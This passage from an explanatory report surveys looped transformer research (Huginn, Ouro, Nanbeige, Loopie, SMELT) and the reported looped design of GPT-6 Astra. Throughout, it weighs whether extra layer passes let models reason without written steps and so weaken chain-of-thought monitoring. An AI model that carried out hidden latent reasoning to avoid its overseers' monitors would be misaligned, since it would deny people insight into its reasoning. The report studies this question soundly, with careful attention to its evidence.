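In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler test. They instructed Huginn to give only the final answer to GSM8K problems, showed it example answers in the same form, and varied the number of loops.

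| Loops | GSM8K accuracy, no written steps |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 4.5% |
| 16 | 4.8% |
| 32 | 4.9% |
| 64 | 4.7% |
| 128 | 4.9% |
| 256 | 4.6% |

With written steps, Huginn scored 24.9% under strict scoring and 38.1% under lenient scoring. The rule made no difference to the answers without steps.

This test equalized neither compute nor serial depth. A 100-token solution at 32 loops per token passes through about 13,200 layers in sequence, while a single answer token at 256 loops passes through 1,028. Even so, a shortage of depth is a poor explanation for the result, because accuracy stopped rising at 32 loops and was no higher at 256.

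Huginn's training may explain this result. The loops were trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, and in a worked solution the next token rarely depends on more than a small part of the calculation. Nothing in that training rewarded Huginn for solving a whole word problem before writing its first word. The test is strong evidence that looping alone did not teach Huginn to replace CoT, but weaker evidence about looped models trained for that purpose.

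### Looking for steps inside the loops

Lu and colleagues also looked for intermediate results in the hidden states. They used arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where a model working step by step should reach 6 before 7. Huginn ran 16 loops on each problem and answered without writing out any steps.

Lu and colleagues read the hidden states with the logit lens and a variant they call the coda lens, which runs Huginn's two closing layers before converting the state into word probabilities. After the core's fourth layer, the logit lens produced words like "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens produced digits from the same vector. After the core's first layer, the logit lens produced digits and the coda lens produced words like "answer". They suggest that the fourth layer's output is unusual because it has to serve both the next loop and the closing layers.

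Lu and colleagues then restricted the analysis to the most readable layer for each lens and tracked the ranks of the intermediate result, 6, and the final result, 7, where rank 1 is the most probable token. In step-by-step reasoning, the 6 should rise first and the 7 later. But both rose quickly in the first few loops, and the 7 was ahead from the start. Around loop 6, the two briefly swapped places in most examples. Lu and colleagues think this could mean the model was rechecking its answer, but they did not pursue the idea.

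By contrast, Brauer and colleagues saw intermediate numbers appear one after another in successive layers of DeepSeek V3. But Huginn is hard to test this on. It got only 19% of the sums right, and only 67 questions remained after Lu and colleagues kept the correct ones with single-digit results. The model might recall some answers to sums this small without calculating. Both lenses can also miss information that the model stores in a form unlike its output vocabulary. Lu and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out hidden reasoning.

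*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) describes two probing studies of Huginn, both of which found little evidence of latent reasoning. It notes that both studies examined a general-purpose pretrained model. The paper's own experiments use much smaller looped transformers, mostly with a four-layer core.

Geiping and colleagues had looked at the same question more informally, by plotting how the hidden states change from loop to loop. For many tokens, the state settles at a fixed point. For others, such as the "3" in a GSM8K problem about a three-egg omelette, it moves in a regular orbit. They suggest the orbits may be a new way of organizing a computation. Ordinary transformers trained on arithmetic sometimes show periodic patterns too, so an orbit could be part of a calculation, but nobody can tell from its shape whether it is. The fixed points are easier to interpret, and probably account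 for some of the levelling off, because another loop has no effect on a state that has stopped changing.

### Adding loops to a finished model

Training a looped model from scratch is expensive, and most good existing language models have no loops. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) converted three of these into looped models, each with about a billion parameters: TinyLlama, OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3.2 1B.

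Of TinyLlama's 22 layers, McLeish and colleagues kept the first four as opening layers, removed the next six, made the following eight the repeated core, and kept the last four as closing layers. They added a matrix like Huginn's to combine the core's output with e. Looping works in a model not trained for it because each transformer layer adds its result to the same running vector, so a later layer's output is at least roughly the kind of input an earlier layer can use. The converted model still needs more training to loop well. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026), which names McLeish and colleagues' work as its closest precedent, treats the mismatch between a block's output and its usual input as a central difficulty.

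McLeish and colleagues began training with few loops and gradually raised the average number, which saved compute without hurting the model. Starting from existing weights saved far more. They trained one looped model from Llama's layers and another with the same architecture from random weights, and estimated from the loss curves that the second would need at least 950 billion tokens to match the first.

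For the main experiment they trained looped and ordinary versions on the same 50 billion tokens of mathematical web text. These are the GSM8K scores for TinyLlama:

| Loops when tested | Effective layers | Trained with 4 loops on average | Trained with 32 loops on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 17.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 24 | 32.4 | 24.2 |
| 4 | 40 | 38.0 | 39.7 |
| 8 | 72 | 37.7 | 45.3 |
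| 16 | 136 | 37.7 | 44.7 |
| 32 | 264 | 37.9 | 45.0 |
| Ordinary TinyLlama | 22 | 26.6 | 26.6 |

The second row is close to a matched comparison at inference. The looped model passes each token through 24 layers and the ordinary one through 22, and the looped model leads by almost six points with 73% of the parameters. More loops widen the lead to 11 points for the model trained with four loops and to 18 for the model trained with 32. Gains again level off early, at four and eight loops respectively. Looping helps less on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 is drawn. The best looped version of TinyLlama scores 29.0% there, and the ordinary one scores 24.0%.

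Looped models also use more training compute per token. For an ordinary model with N parameters and D training tokens, the usual estimate is 6ND operations. Each parameter takes two operations per token in the forward pass and four in backpropagation. With truncated backpropagation, the estimate is (6N₁ + 2N₂)D, where N₁ counts the parameters that backpropagation covers and N₂ counts those in earlier loops, which run forward only. Both count a parameter once for each time the model uses it. By layer count, TinyLlama with four loops uses about 1.8 times as much compute per token as the original, before the saving from the gradual start.

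McLeish and colleagues plotted accuracy against training compute and found that looped and ordinary models were about level at low compute. With more compute, the ordinary models' accuracy levelled off while the looped models' kept rising. This pattern held for all three base models. But every model trained on the same 50 billion tokens, so the ordinary ones stopped at a lower total compute. The looped models' advantage at the highest compute therefore depends on the assumption that the ordinary ones would have stayed flat with more training, which looks likely from the curves but is untested.

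The looped TinyLlama's lead over the ordinary one on GSM8K shrank with better training data. With an average of four loops in training, the lead was 11 points on mathematical web text alone. On a mixture of web text, general instruction data and mathematical instruction data, the looped model scored 51.2% and the ordinary one 45.2%. This training followed a first phase on plain web text to repair the damage from removing layers. The looped model then matched or beat the ordinary one on the general benchmarks too, whereas it fell more than eight points behind on ARC-Easy when the repair phase was skipped. The repaired model also outscored Huginn on GSM8K and MMLU with a far smaller training run of its own, although TinyLlama had already been trained on three trillion tokens.

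These are the best-controlled results for looping in this line of work, at a scale of one billion parameters. The GSM8K prompts included a worked example, so the models presumably wrote out their steps in both conditions, and the results concern loops added to written reasoning. McLeish and colleagues did not test whether the ordinary model could close the gap by using the same extra inference compute for longer solutions or several attempts per problem.

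## Ouro, Nanbeige and Loopie: repeating layers compared with adding parameters

Huginn and the looped TinyLlama did better on arithmetic than ordinary models with similar parameter counts. But running 24 layers four times takes about as much compute as running 96 separate layers once, so a developer with enough compute for one usually has enough for the other. The 96-layer model could in principle match the looped one by learning the same 24 layers of weights four times. So if the looped model does better at equal compute, the advantage must come from how it learns, or from memory and other practical factors.

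Ouro, Nanbeige4.2 and Loopie are the main attempts to improve full-scale language models by looping their layers. The finished versions of all three still write a chain of thought, so their scores measure what looping adds to written reasoning.

### Ouro: four passes and an exit gate

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a ByteDance-led team, introduced Ouro in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48. Each token goes through the whole stack four times, for 96 or 192 effective layers. Unlike Huginn, Ouro has no separate opening and closing layers, and it starts from the word embeddings instead of noise.

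After each pass, a small exit gate outputs λ, the probability of stopping there if the model hasn't stopped already. Suppose λ is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 after the first three passes. The model then stops after pass one with probability 0.1, after pass two with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and after pass three with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315. Pass four gets the remaining 0.315. When generating text, the model adds up these stopping probabilities pass by pass and stops once the total reaches a threshold set by the user. A threshold of 0.6 would stop it after pass three, where the total is 0.685.

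During pretraining, Ouro predicts the next token after every pass. The loss at each position is:

- loss = Σₜ p(t) ℓ(t) − β H(p)

Here ℓ(t) is the prediction loss after pass t, p(t) is the probability of stopping there, and H(p) is the entropy of those probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. Without the entropy term, almost all the probability would end up on the last pass. Later passes tend to predict better, so the gate assigns them more probability. They then get more of the training signal, which improves them further.

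A second stage freezes the language model and trains only the gate, teaching it to continue when the latest pass lowered the loss by more than 0.005. On MMLU, stopping after 2.5 passes on average gave 66% accuracy, compared with 67% for all four. A much simpler rule, stopping when the hidden state is barely changing, came within one or two points of the trained gate. In practice the gate may not save any computation yet. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, points out that the released Hugging Face code runs all the passes before choosing which output to use.

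### Ouro's scores and its training data

The team trained Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens of public data. They began with eight passes, but the loss kept spiking, so they cut the number to four after three trillion tokens. At that point they also copied each of the 24 layers to create the 48-layer model.

They report that the two models match ordinary models two to three times as large. The table gives base-model scores in percent. BBH is a collection of varied reasoning tasks, and HumanEval tests programming.

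| | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3-4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training tokens (trillions) | 7.7 | 36 | 7.7 | 36 | 12 |
| Parameters counted once per pass (billions) | 5.6 | 4 | 10.4 | 8 | 12 |
| MMLU | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| BBH | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 | 78.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 60.9 | 63.7 | 66.4 | 66.1 | 72.4 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 77.2 |
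| MATH-500 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 | 83.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 | 46.3 |

None of these baselines had the same training data as Ouro. Across all the comparison models, training data ranged from 2 to 36 trillion tokens, and the mixtures differed. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, also object to comparing models by stored parameters. They argue that Ouro 2.6B, which uses its weights four times, should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters. Gemma 3 12B is the closest to that size in the table, and Ouro beats it on 9 of the 12 benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues report.

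Ouro used less training compute than the Qwen models it is compared with, so more compute doesn't explain its results. By the usual 6ND estimate, counting the early eight-pass phase, Ouro 1.4B used about 40% as much as Qwen3-4B, and Ouro 2.6B used less than a third as much as Qwen3-8B. Better-chosen data might explain the results, since Ouro's last 300 billion training tokens included many questions with worked solutions. Ouro 2.6B leads Qwen3-8B by 29 points on MATH-500 but is slightly behind on GSM8K, which also tests mathematics. Looping alone seems unlikely to produce such uneven results.

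Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on 8.3 million examples, mostly mathematics and code, to make Ouro-Thinking, which writes long reasoning traces. On AIME 2025, the 2.6-billion-parameter version scores 50.3%, about level with Qwen3-4B at 51.3% and well behind Qwen3-8B at 66.7%. But it leads Qwen3-8B by about a point on each of two other sets of hard mathematics problems, OlympiadBench and BeyondAIME. The claim that it matches an 8B model therefore holds on only some tests of written reasoning.

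The number of passes makes a large difference to the AIME 2025 scores:

| Passes when tested | Ouro-Thinking 1.4B | Ouro-Thinking 2.6B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 40.7 |
| 3 | 43.3 | 50.7 |
| 4 (as in training) | 46.3 | 50.3 |
| 5 | 47.0 | 49.3 |
| 6 | 43.0 | 46.0 |
| 8 | 38.0 | 24.3 |

The near-zero scores at one pass are weak evidence that the problems need loops. In a four-pass model from the team's scaling experiments, the gate gave the first pass an average weight of 0.04%, so that pass probably got very little training in making predictions. Ouro's drop after five passes is more informative, because Huginn, which was trained with a random number of loops, held its accuracy far beyond its usual range.

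All these scores come from a model that loops on each token and also writes out its reasoning. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether extra loops could replace the written reasoning, or whether an ordinary model could do as well by using the same compute to write more of it. They also tried reinforcement learning, which normally produces the strongest written reasoning, but it did not improve on fine-tuning, partly because fast text-generation software assumes a fixed number of layers per token.

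### Are N loops worth N times the layers?

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi et al., 2025) made an influential early case that repeating layers works nearly as well as adding parameters, at least for reasoning. On synthetic problems such as addition, k layers looped L times performed nearly as well as kL separate layers. The paper also proved that a looped transformer can simulate T steps of chain of thought with T loops.

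In theory, loops could solve some problems in fewer sequential steps than a chain of hidden-state steps. Zhu and colleagues consider whether one point in a network can be reached from another. A looped transformer can first find all connections of length two, then join pairs of those to get length four, then eight. The number of loops therefore grows with the logarithm of the distance, while the best known bound for a chain of hidden-state steps grows with the distance. The proof counts sequential steps, not total computation. It also needs a very wide model in which every position can attend to every other, whereas language models attend only to the current and earlier positions.

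Zhu and colleagues' most direct evidence for looping comes from small models that evaluate arithmetic expressions such as (a × b) + (c − d), keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The models must answer without writing out any steps. Accuracy is the percentage of correct answers on the longest expressions in each setting, from the best of three runs.

| Layers × passes | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
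| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 1 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 12 × 1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| 6 × 2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 3 × 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 2 × 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |

The models in the last four rows all run 12 layers per token, so they use about the same compute. Three layers looped four times beat 12 separate layers by 57 points on the longest expressions, with a quarter of the layer parameters. The 12-layer model could represent the same solution, but it would have to learn the rules of arithmetic again in each layer that needs them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that sharing weights narrows the range of solutions that training has to search. This would also explain why their looped models learned to answer three-step factual questions from fewer examples.

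Looping doesn't help a model store facts. Models of 1 to 40 million parameters that memorized invented biographies stored about two bits per parameter with or without loops. This fits Huginn's results, which were good on GSM8K for its training compute but poor on MMLU.

On ordinary text, the same team found that separate layers did better than repeated ones. They trained looped and ordinary models of several sizes on 20 billion tokens each, with the same number of layers run per token. The ordinary models had higher average scores on six general benchmarks in every comparison. At 1.3 billion parameters, the gap was 1.7 points with two passes and 2.5 with four. At 170 million, it was 2.1 and 3.9 points, so larger models lose less by looping. These are the only language tests in the Ouro paper with equal data for both designs. The benchmarks mostly cover knowledge and common sense, though,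 and a similar test on mathematics might turn out differently.

### How many parameters a loop is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, put a number on the difference. They trained models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 loops, kept the total number of layer runs equal, and fitted this formula to the validation loss:

- L = E + A (N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

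N_once is the number of parameters that run once, N_rec the number inside the loop, r the number of loops and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The exponent φ measures how much looping helps. Running a block r times would be as good as having r separate blocks if φ were 1, and would add nothing if φ were 0.

The measured value of φ is 0.46. Running the looped layers twice is therefore equivalent to giving them 2^0.46, or 1.38, times as many parameters, and running them four times is equivalent to giving them 1.89 times as many. The compute for those layers doubles or quadruples. In the paper's example, a 410-million-parameter model with four loops matches an ordinary 580-million-parameter model, but takes as much compute to train as a one-billion-parameter model.

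This is probably the origin of a figure that appears in discussions of GPT-6 Astra. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from September 2026, quotes a claim that running a block twice gives a model 1.38 times its effective parameters, so a 10-trillion-parameter model could perform like one of 13.8 trillion. No source is given for the claim, but the number matches. But the formula applies the multiplier only to the parameters inside the loop. If half the model's parameters are in the loop, the whole model's effective parameter count rises by a factor of 1.19. In the 410-million-parameter example, the formula implies that roughly 190 million parameters are in the loop and 220 million are outside it.

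Validation loss averages over all the tokens in ordinary text, most of which need little reasoning. A loop may be worth more than 1.38 on multi-step problems, as the arithmetic experiment suggests, and less than that on recall.

### What looping saves and costs in Nanbeige4.2-3B

Looping can make sense for a model that has to fit on a laptop, even if it is at a disadvantage in compute. Nanbeige4.2-3B, from the AI lab of the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, is such a model. It passes each token through 22 blocks, or layers, then through the same 22 again. The table compares it with two ordinary alternatives, using rounded counts of three billion parameters in the blocks and about one billion in the embedding and output layers, and assuming two bytes per parameter.

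| | 22 blocks, once | 22 blocks, twice | 44 separate blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters in the blocks | 3 billion | 3 billion | 6 billion |
| Memory for all weights | 8 GB | 8 GB | 14 GB |
| Operations per token in the blocks | 6 billion | 12 billion | 12 billion |
| Sets of cached results per past token | 22 | 44 | 44 |

Running the blocks a second time doubles their compute. The weights take up 6 GB less than those of 44 separate blocks would, but the cache of past tokens is no smaller. Block 1, for example, receives different input on its second run and so produces different results, and the model has to store both sets.

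In a long conversation, the attention cache can take up more memory than repeating layers saves on weights. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that even after he fixed five software bugs, the doubled attention cache still made the model unusable for long agent tasks on a Mac. Processing the prompt in smaller pieces let him use contexts 2.7 times as long on a machine with 32 GiB of memory.

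According to the technical report *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), sharing one cache between the two passes halved the cache size but consistently lost some of the improvement from looping, so the developers kept both caches. Ouro had more encouraging results when it kept only the fourth pass's cache while generating text. Its GSM8K score stayed at 78.9% after rounding, and its MATH-500 score fell by two points. Keeping only the first pass's cache lowered its GSM8K score to 18.7%. Ouro still needed all four caches to process the prompt, because sharing them at that stage lowered its GSM8K score by more than ten points.

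The lab chose two passes because additional passes improved the model only marginally, slowed training considerably and made it less stable. With two passes, the model kept about 75% of a standard transformer's "token efficiency", the report's term for what is apparently training speed. The lab also found that looping from the start of training worked much better than converting a finished model. McLeish and colleagues had shown that conversion saves a great deal of compute, but Nanbeige trained on 28 trillion tokens, and at that scale a better final model may matter more than saving compute.

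The finished model does very well for its size. It scores 87.4% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 81.7% for Qwen3.5-9B, and 82.8% on the February 2026 Harvard–MIT mathematics contest, compared with 69.6%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, it scores 63.6% and Qwen3.5-9B scores 53.1%. It also writes a lot. At one stage of training, its answers to programming problems averaged 15,000 tokens.

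It is not known how much of this is due to the second pass. Nanbeige4.2 scored 7 points higher on GSM8K and 17 higher on GPQA than the lab's previous 3-billion-parameter base model, but it was also trained on more and better data, with a larger share of mathematics, code and synthetic questions. The report doesn't include a one-pass version trained on the same data, or a model with 44 separate blocks that uses the same amount of compute.

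### Loopie: the same training time as a larger model

Gao and colleagues designed Loopie to win the comparison that Ouro lost on ordinary text. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. The larger Loopie has 20 billion parameters and uses about 2 billion for each token.

Loopie runs each layer twice before the next one runs, so three layers run in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Ouro and Nanbeige would run them 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. The serial depth is the same, but running a layer twice in a row is easier to organize when the layers are spread across many processors. The weights may also work better this way, since both runs of a layer receive input from nearly the same stage of the computation. In a smaller Loopie with 6 billion parameters, repeating the whole stack was slightly better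 at first, but repeating each layer overtook it after about 1.2 trillion training tokens.

Gao and colleagues started from an ordinary Qwen3-type model with 30 billion parameters, 48 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. They halved the layers to 24 and ran each one twice, which kept the compute the same. Storing fewer layers reduced the memory needed for intermediate results during training, so each processor could handle twice as many texts at once and worked more efficiently. They used the time saved to enlarge the model to 27 layers and 2,304 numbers per hidden state, so that a training step took as long as it did for the original.

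The paper calls this comparison compute-matched, but it matched time, not the number of operations. It estimates that Loopie's main layers perform (27 × 2 × 2,304²) / (48 × 2,048²) = 1.42 times as many operations per token as the ordinary model's. Someone paying for processors by the hour may reasonably care more about time. But the time saving depends on memory being the bottleneck, so Loopie's advantage could shrink on hardware with enough memory for the ordinary model to use the larger batches too.

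Both models trained on 800 billion tokens. Loopie trailed until about 600 billion and then stayed ahead on the average of eight benchmarks, with two-thirds of the stored parameters. Smaller looped models also outperformed ordinary ones at four other sizes, where the ordinary models used between 0.15 billion and 1 billion parameters per token. All eight benchmarks test general knowledge, reading and common sense, as MMLU and HellaSwag do. Looping has usually done worst on such tests, which makes the result more impressive, but the comparison leaves out mathematics and written reasoning. The final Loopie Thinking model was trained on another two trillion tokens of instruction and reasoning data, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and it writes out its reasoning.

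Gao and colleagues chose two loops after testing a small model with either N loops or N times as many stored layers. The extra layers did better, and the benefit of each further loop fell quickly after the second. Gao and colleagues say more loops may still be useful for studying reasoning, or where inference compute is cheap.

### Restoring the lost parameters

A looped model that uses as much compute as an ordinary one usually has fewer parameters, so it stores fewer facts. Mixture-of-experts models can avoid this, because adding experts increases the parameter count while each token still uses the same number of experts.

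*SMELT* (September 2026) uses this to make a stricter comparison than Loopie's. According to Raschka, its researchers ran the middle half of a model's layers twice, narrowed the hidden states to offset the extra compute, and then added experts to restore the original parameter count. They also adjusted the attention layers to keep the cache about the same size. They estimate from curves fitted to models with up to 54 billion parameters that looping reaches the same validation loss with 6.8 to 18% less training compute.

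That is a real but modest advantage at roughly equal parameters, compute and cache. It need not conflict with Schwethelm and colleagues' finding that running a block twice is worth only 1.38 separate blocks, because they measured models that lose parameters by sharing weights. SMELT makes up for the lost parameters by adding experts, which take memory but almost no compute per token.

Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) is designed to save compute by looping only on the tokens that need it. A small network called a router uses each token's hidden state to determine whether it gets one, two or three passes. In one version the router assigns the number at the start, while in another it selects at each pass which tokens go on to the next. Because many tokens stop early, the model can train on more text for the same compute.

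At 135 million parameters, the smallest size tested, an ordinary transformer did best for equal training compute. At larger sizes, Mixture-of-Recursions matched it and often beat it, mostly when the training budget was small. With the largest budget, the curves were very close, according to Raschka. So it isn't clear that the advantage would last through a training run as long as Ouro's or Nanbeige's.

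### Why loop counts have stayed low

Huginn averaged about 32 loops in training, while Ouro uses four and Nanbeige and Loopie use two. The lower counts are partly due to diminishing returns from extra loops and partly due to unstable training. Ouro's loss spiked when it was trained with eight loops, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that repeating the same weights amplifies small disturbances as the training signal travels back through the loops.

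*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes three studies from 2026 that deal with this problem at smaller scale. Fu and colleagues found that plain looped transformers with 318 million parameters got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, while a modified version trained with up to 12. Performance became unpredictable when a model ran more loops than it had trained with, which resembles Ouro's decline. Parcae and DeepLoop propose other ways to stabilize training, and DeepLoop's experiments stop at seven loops. These details come from a summary that the post's author asked an AI model to write without having read most of the papers, so they need checking against the originals.

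*Looping Beyond Twice* (October 2026) tests a training method for using more than two loops in mixture-of-experts models of about 100 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Its main baselines are the same layers run once and three other looped designs with the same data and number of loops. These comparisons can show whether the training method makes extra loops useful, but a developer choosing between a third loop and a larger model would also need an ordinary baseline with equal compute.

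### PonderLM-2: an extra vector before each token

PonderLM-2 (Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds computation by inserting extra positions into the sequence rather than repeating layers within a pass. Before predicting each token, the model feeds its final hidden state at the current position back in as an extra input. Each written token therefore takes two passes, and the second can attend to the cached results of the first.

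Doing this exactly would rule out parallel training, as with other hidden-state feedback. Zeng and colleagues instead approximate it with Jacobi iteration, which starts with rough guesses for all the extra vectors and updates them together a few times, much like Wang and colleagues' parallel passes.

A PonderLM-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters did better than Pythia-2.8B, both at predicting text and on general benchmarks, after training on the same 300 billion tokens. The two need about the same compute to run, since PonderLM-2 has half the parameters but uses them twice per token. PonderLM-2 needs more compute to train, because every round of Jacobi iteration is another pass through the model. Pythia is also an old and fairly weak baseline by current standards, though the shared data makes this a fairer test of architecture than Ouro's comparison with Qwen3. Adding more vectors before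 each token improved the results further. These gains are over an ordinary model that predicts each token directly, and the experiment does not compare the extra vectors with the same number of written reasoning tokens.

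## GPT-6 Astra: reported layer repetition in a frontier model

The looped language models in published work have been fairly small, reaching about 54 billion parameters in the SMELT experiments. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, is probably a much larger looped model, but the evidence is a news report citing an unnamed source and what OpenAI did and didn't say in reply.

### The report and the reply

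On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing Astra, The Information reported that the model uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, traces the claim to one anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, The Information also compared the technique to Huginn's and reported that OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the model's chain of thought readable.

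Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours. He called the reporting confused and wrote that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which was released in 2023. Several other OpenAI researchers made similar statements. Pachocki did not deny that Astra loops its layers. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post.

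Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses some form of looping, partly because the technique has worked in smaller models. He also points out that a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4 would fit Pachocki's statement equally well. The lack of an outright denial is some evidence for the report, since a denial would have ended the controversy, but AI companies often refuse to discuss their architectures.

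*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later. OpenAI's publications since then have been less specific. Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, discusses why monitoring a model's reasoning is important and difficult. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) reported that "some architectural changes" improve a model's reasoning without CoT. According to Inc. Russia, the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so Astra's design may well be one of those changes, but the study's summary does not mention looping. Kahn and some other journalists now treat the looping as established, but the public evidence supports only calling it reported. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for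 chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

### What a factor of two allows

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count. If it was 120, an invented figure borrowed from the blog Astral Codex Ten, Astra could run each token through at most 240 layers. Very different designs could reach that limit. All the numbers in this table are invented.

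| Design | Layers stored | Layers run per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 240 separate layers, no loop | 240 | 240 |
| 120 layers, run twice | 120 | 240 |
| 20 opening layers, 50 layers run four times, 20 closing layers | 90 | 240 |
| 2 opening layers, 4 layers run 59 times, 2 closing layers | 8 | 240 |

Pachocki's bound limits the last column but doesn't determine the number of loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes a guess of three or four loops, which assumes a stack with somewhat fewer layers than GPT-4's but more than half as many. The last row of the table is Huginn's layout with more loops. Nobody would build a frontier model that way, because eight layers would have to be enormously wide to store enough knowledge.

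Doubling the depth could let a model complete much longer tasks without writing anything down. The same post cites earlier work that measured task length in human working time, in which 1.3 times as many layers was enough to double the length of task models could complete this way. If the relationship held over a larger range, twice as many layers would allow tasks about six times as long. However, the post notes that the experiments had several confounders and that repeated layers probably help less than separate ones.

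### Why Astra still writes out its reasoning

If a problem needs 120,000 layers of computation in sequence, a model with 120 layers per token has to write at least 1,000 tokens to solve it, and a model with 240 has to write at least 500. At the depth Pachocki describes, looping could at best halve the writing such a problem requires, compared with GPT-4's depth. To solve it without writing anything, the model would have to run all 240 layers 500 times before its first word.

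Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why OpenAI doesn't simply let the model loop until it finishes. The first is that a model that runs twice as many layers for each token can generate only half as many tokens with the same compute, and past some point more tokens help more than more layers. The second is that models learn to reason in words partly by imitating people's written reasoning, and nobody has a comparable collection of examples for reasoning in loops. Huginn's results fit this explanation, since extra loops did not make up for missing written steps.

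According to Raschka, Astra is still a reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* says that Astra often answers fairly easy problems directly and writes a chain of thought for harder ones, but a shorter one than earlier models wrote. Huginn, Ouro, Nanbeige and Loopie also write out their steps, so Kahn is wrong to describe the final answer as the only natural-language output of a looped transformer.

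Shorter reasoning is weak evidence of looping. Raschka found that Astra uses fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reach the same accuracy, but not fewer tokens overall across its effort settings. He compares this with GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, which uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance. He thinks more capable models use fewer tokens because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less.

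### Astra's scores and where they came from

OpenAI reports in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover.

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes each puzzle to the model and carries out its moves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026):

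| Test setup | Astra's score |
| --- | --- |
| Standard harness, the same for every developer's model | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter harness, with OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts | 99.9% |

The first figure is the one to compare with other companies' models. The 37-point difference comes entirely from software outside the model, so looping can't explain it.

OpenAI has not published results for a version of Astra without loops, so it is unclear how much looping contributed to the remaining 62.7% or to the mathematics score. The training changed too, and OpenAI's announcement credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Raschka thinks that better training methods and data explain most of the improvement, and that The Information overestimated what looping adds. He thinks Astra improved most at operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard,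 and he connects this with reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Macs for models to practise on during reinforcement learning. The model's size may also have changed, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed its parameter count.

Smaller models give a rough idea of how much looping could have helped. Kahn writes that looped transformers have matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, citing studies he doesn't name. In the SMELT experiments, looping saved at most 18% of training compute. That saving would be worth a lot of money in a training run as large as Astra's, but it would hardly explain a jump on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8%, Raschka's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, to at least 62.7%.

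Testing the finished Astra with its loops switched off wouldn't settle the question either. Ouro-Thinking failed almost completely when limited to a single pass, probably because it had barely been trained to answer that early. A fair test would need a second model trained without loops on the same data and with the same compute.

Any effect of layer repetition is probably easier to detect when models answer without written reasoning, since extra depth per token should matter most there. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without CoT were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if Fable solved 20% of a set of tasks, Astra would solve about 68%.

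That difference is large, but the models come from two companies and differ in much more than looping. Draganover collects evidence that models with lower perplexity (those better at predicting text) consistently do more without CoT after fine-tuning. Pachocki and colleagues found the same for OpenAI's models, along with the effect of architecture. Astra's advantage could therefore come from a better base model, from looping, or from both.

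### More depth from fewer weights, or a setting to turn up

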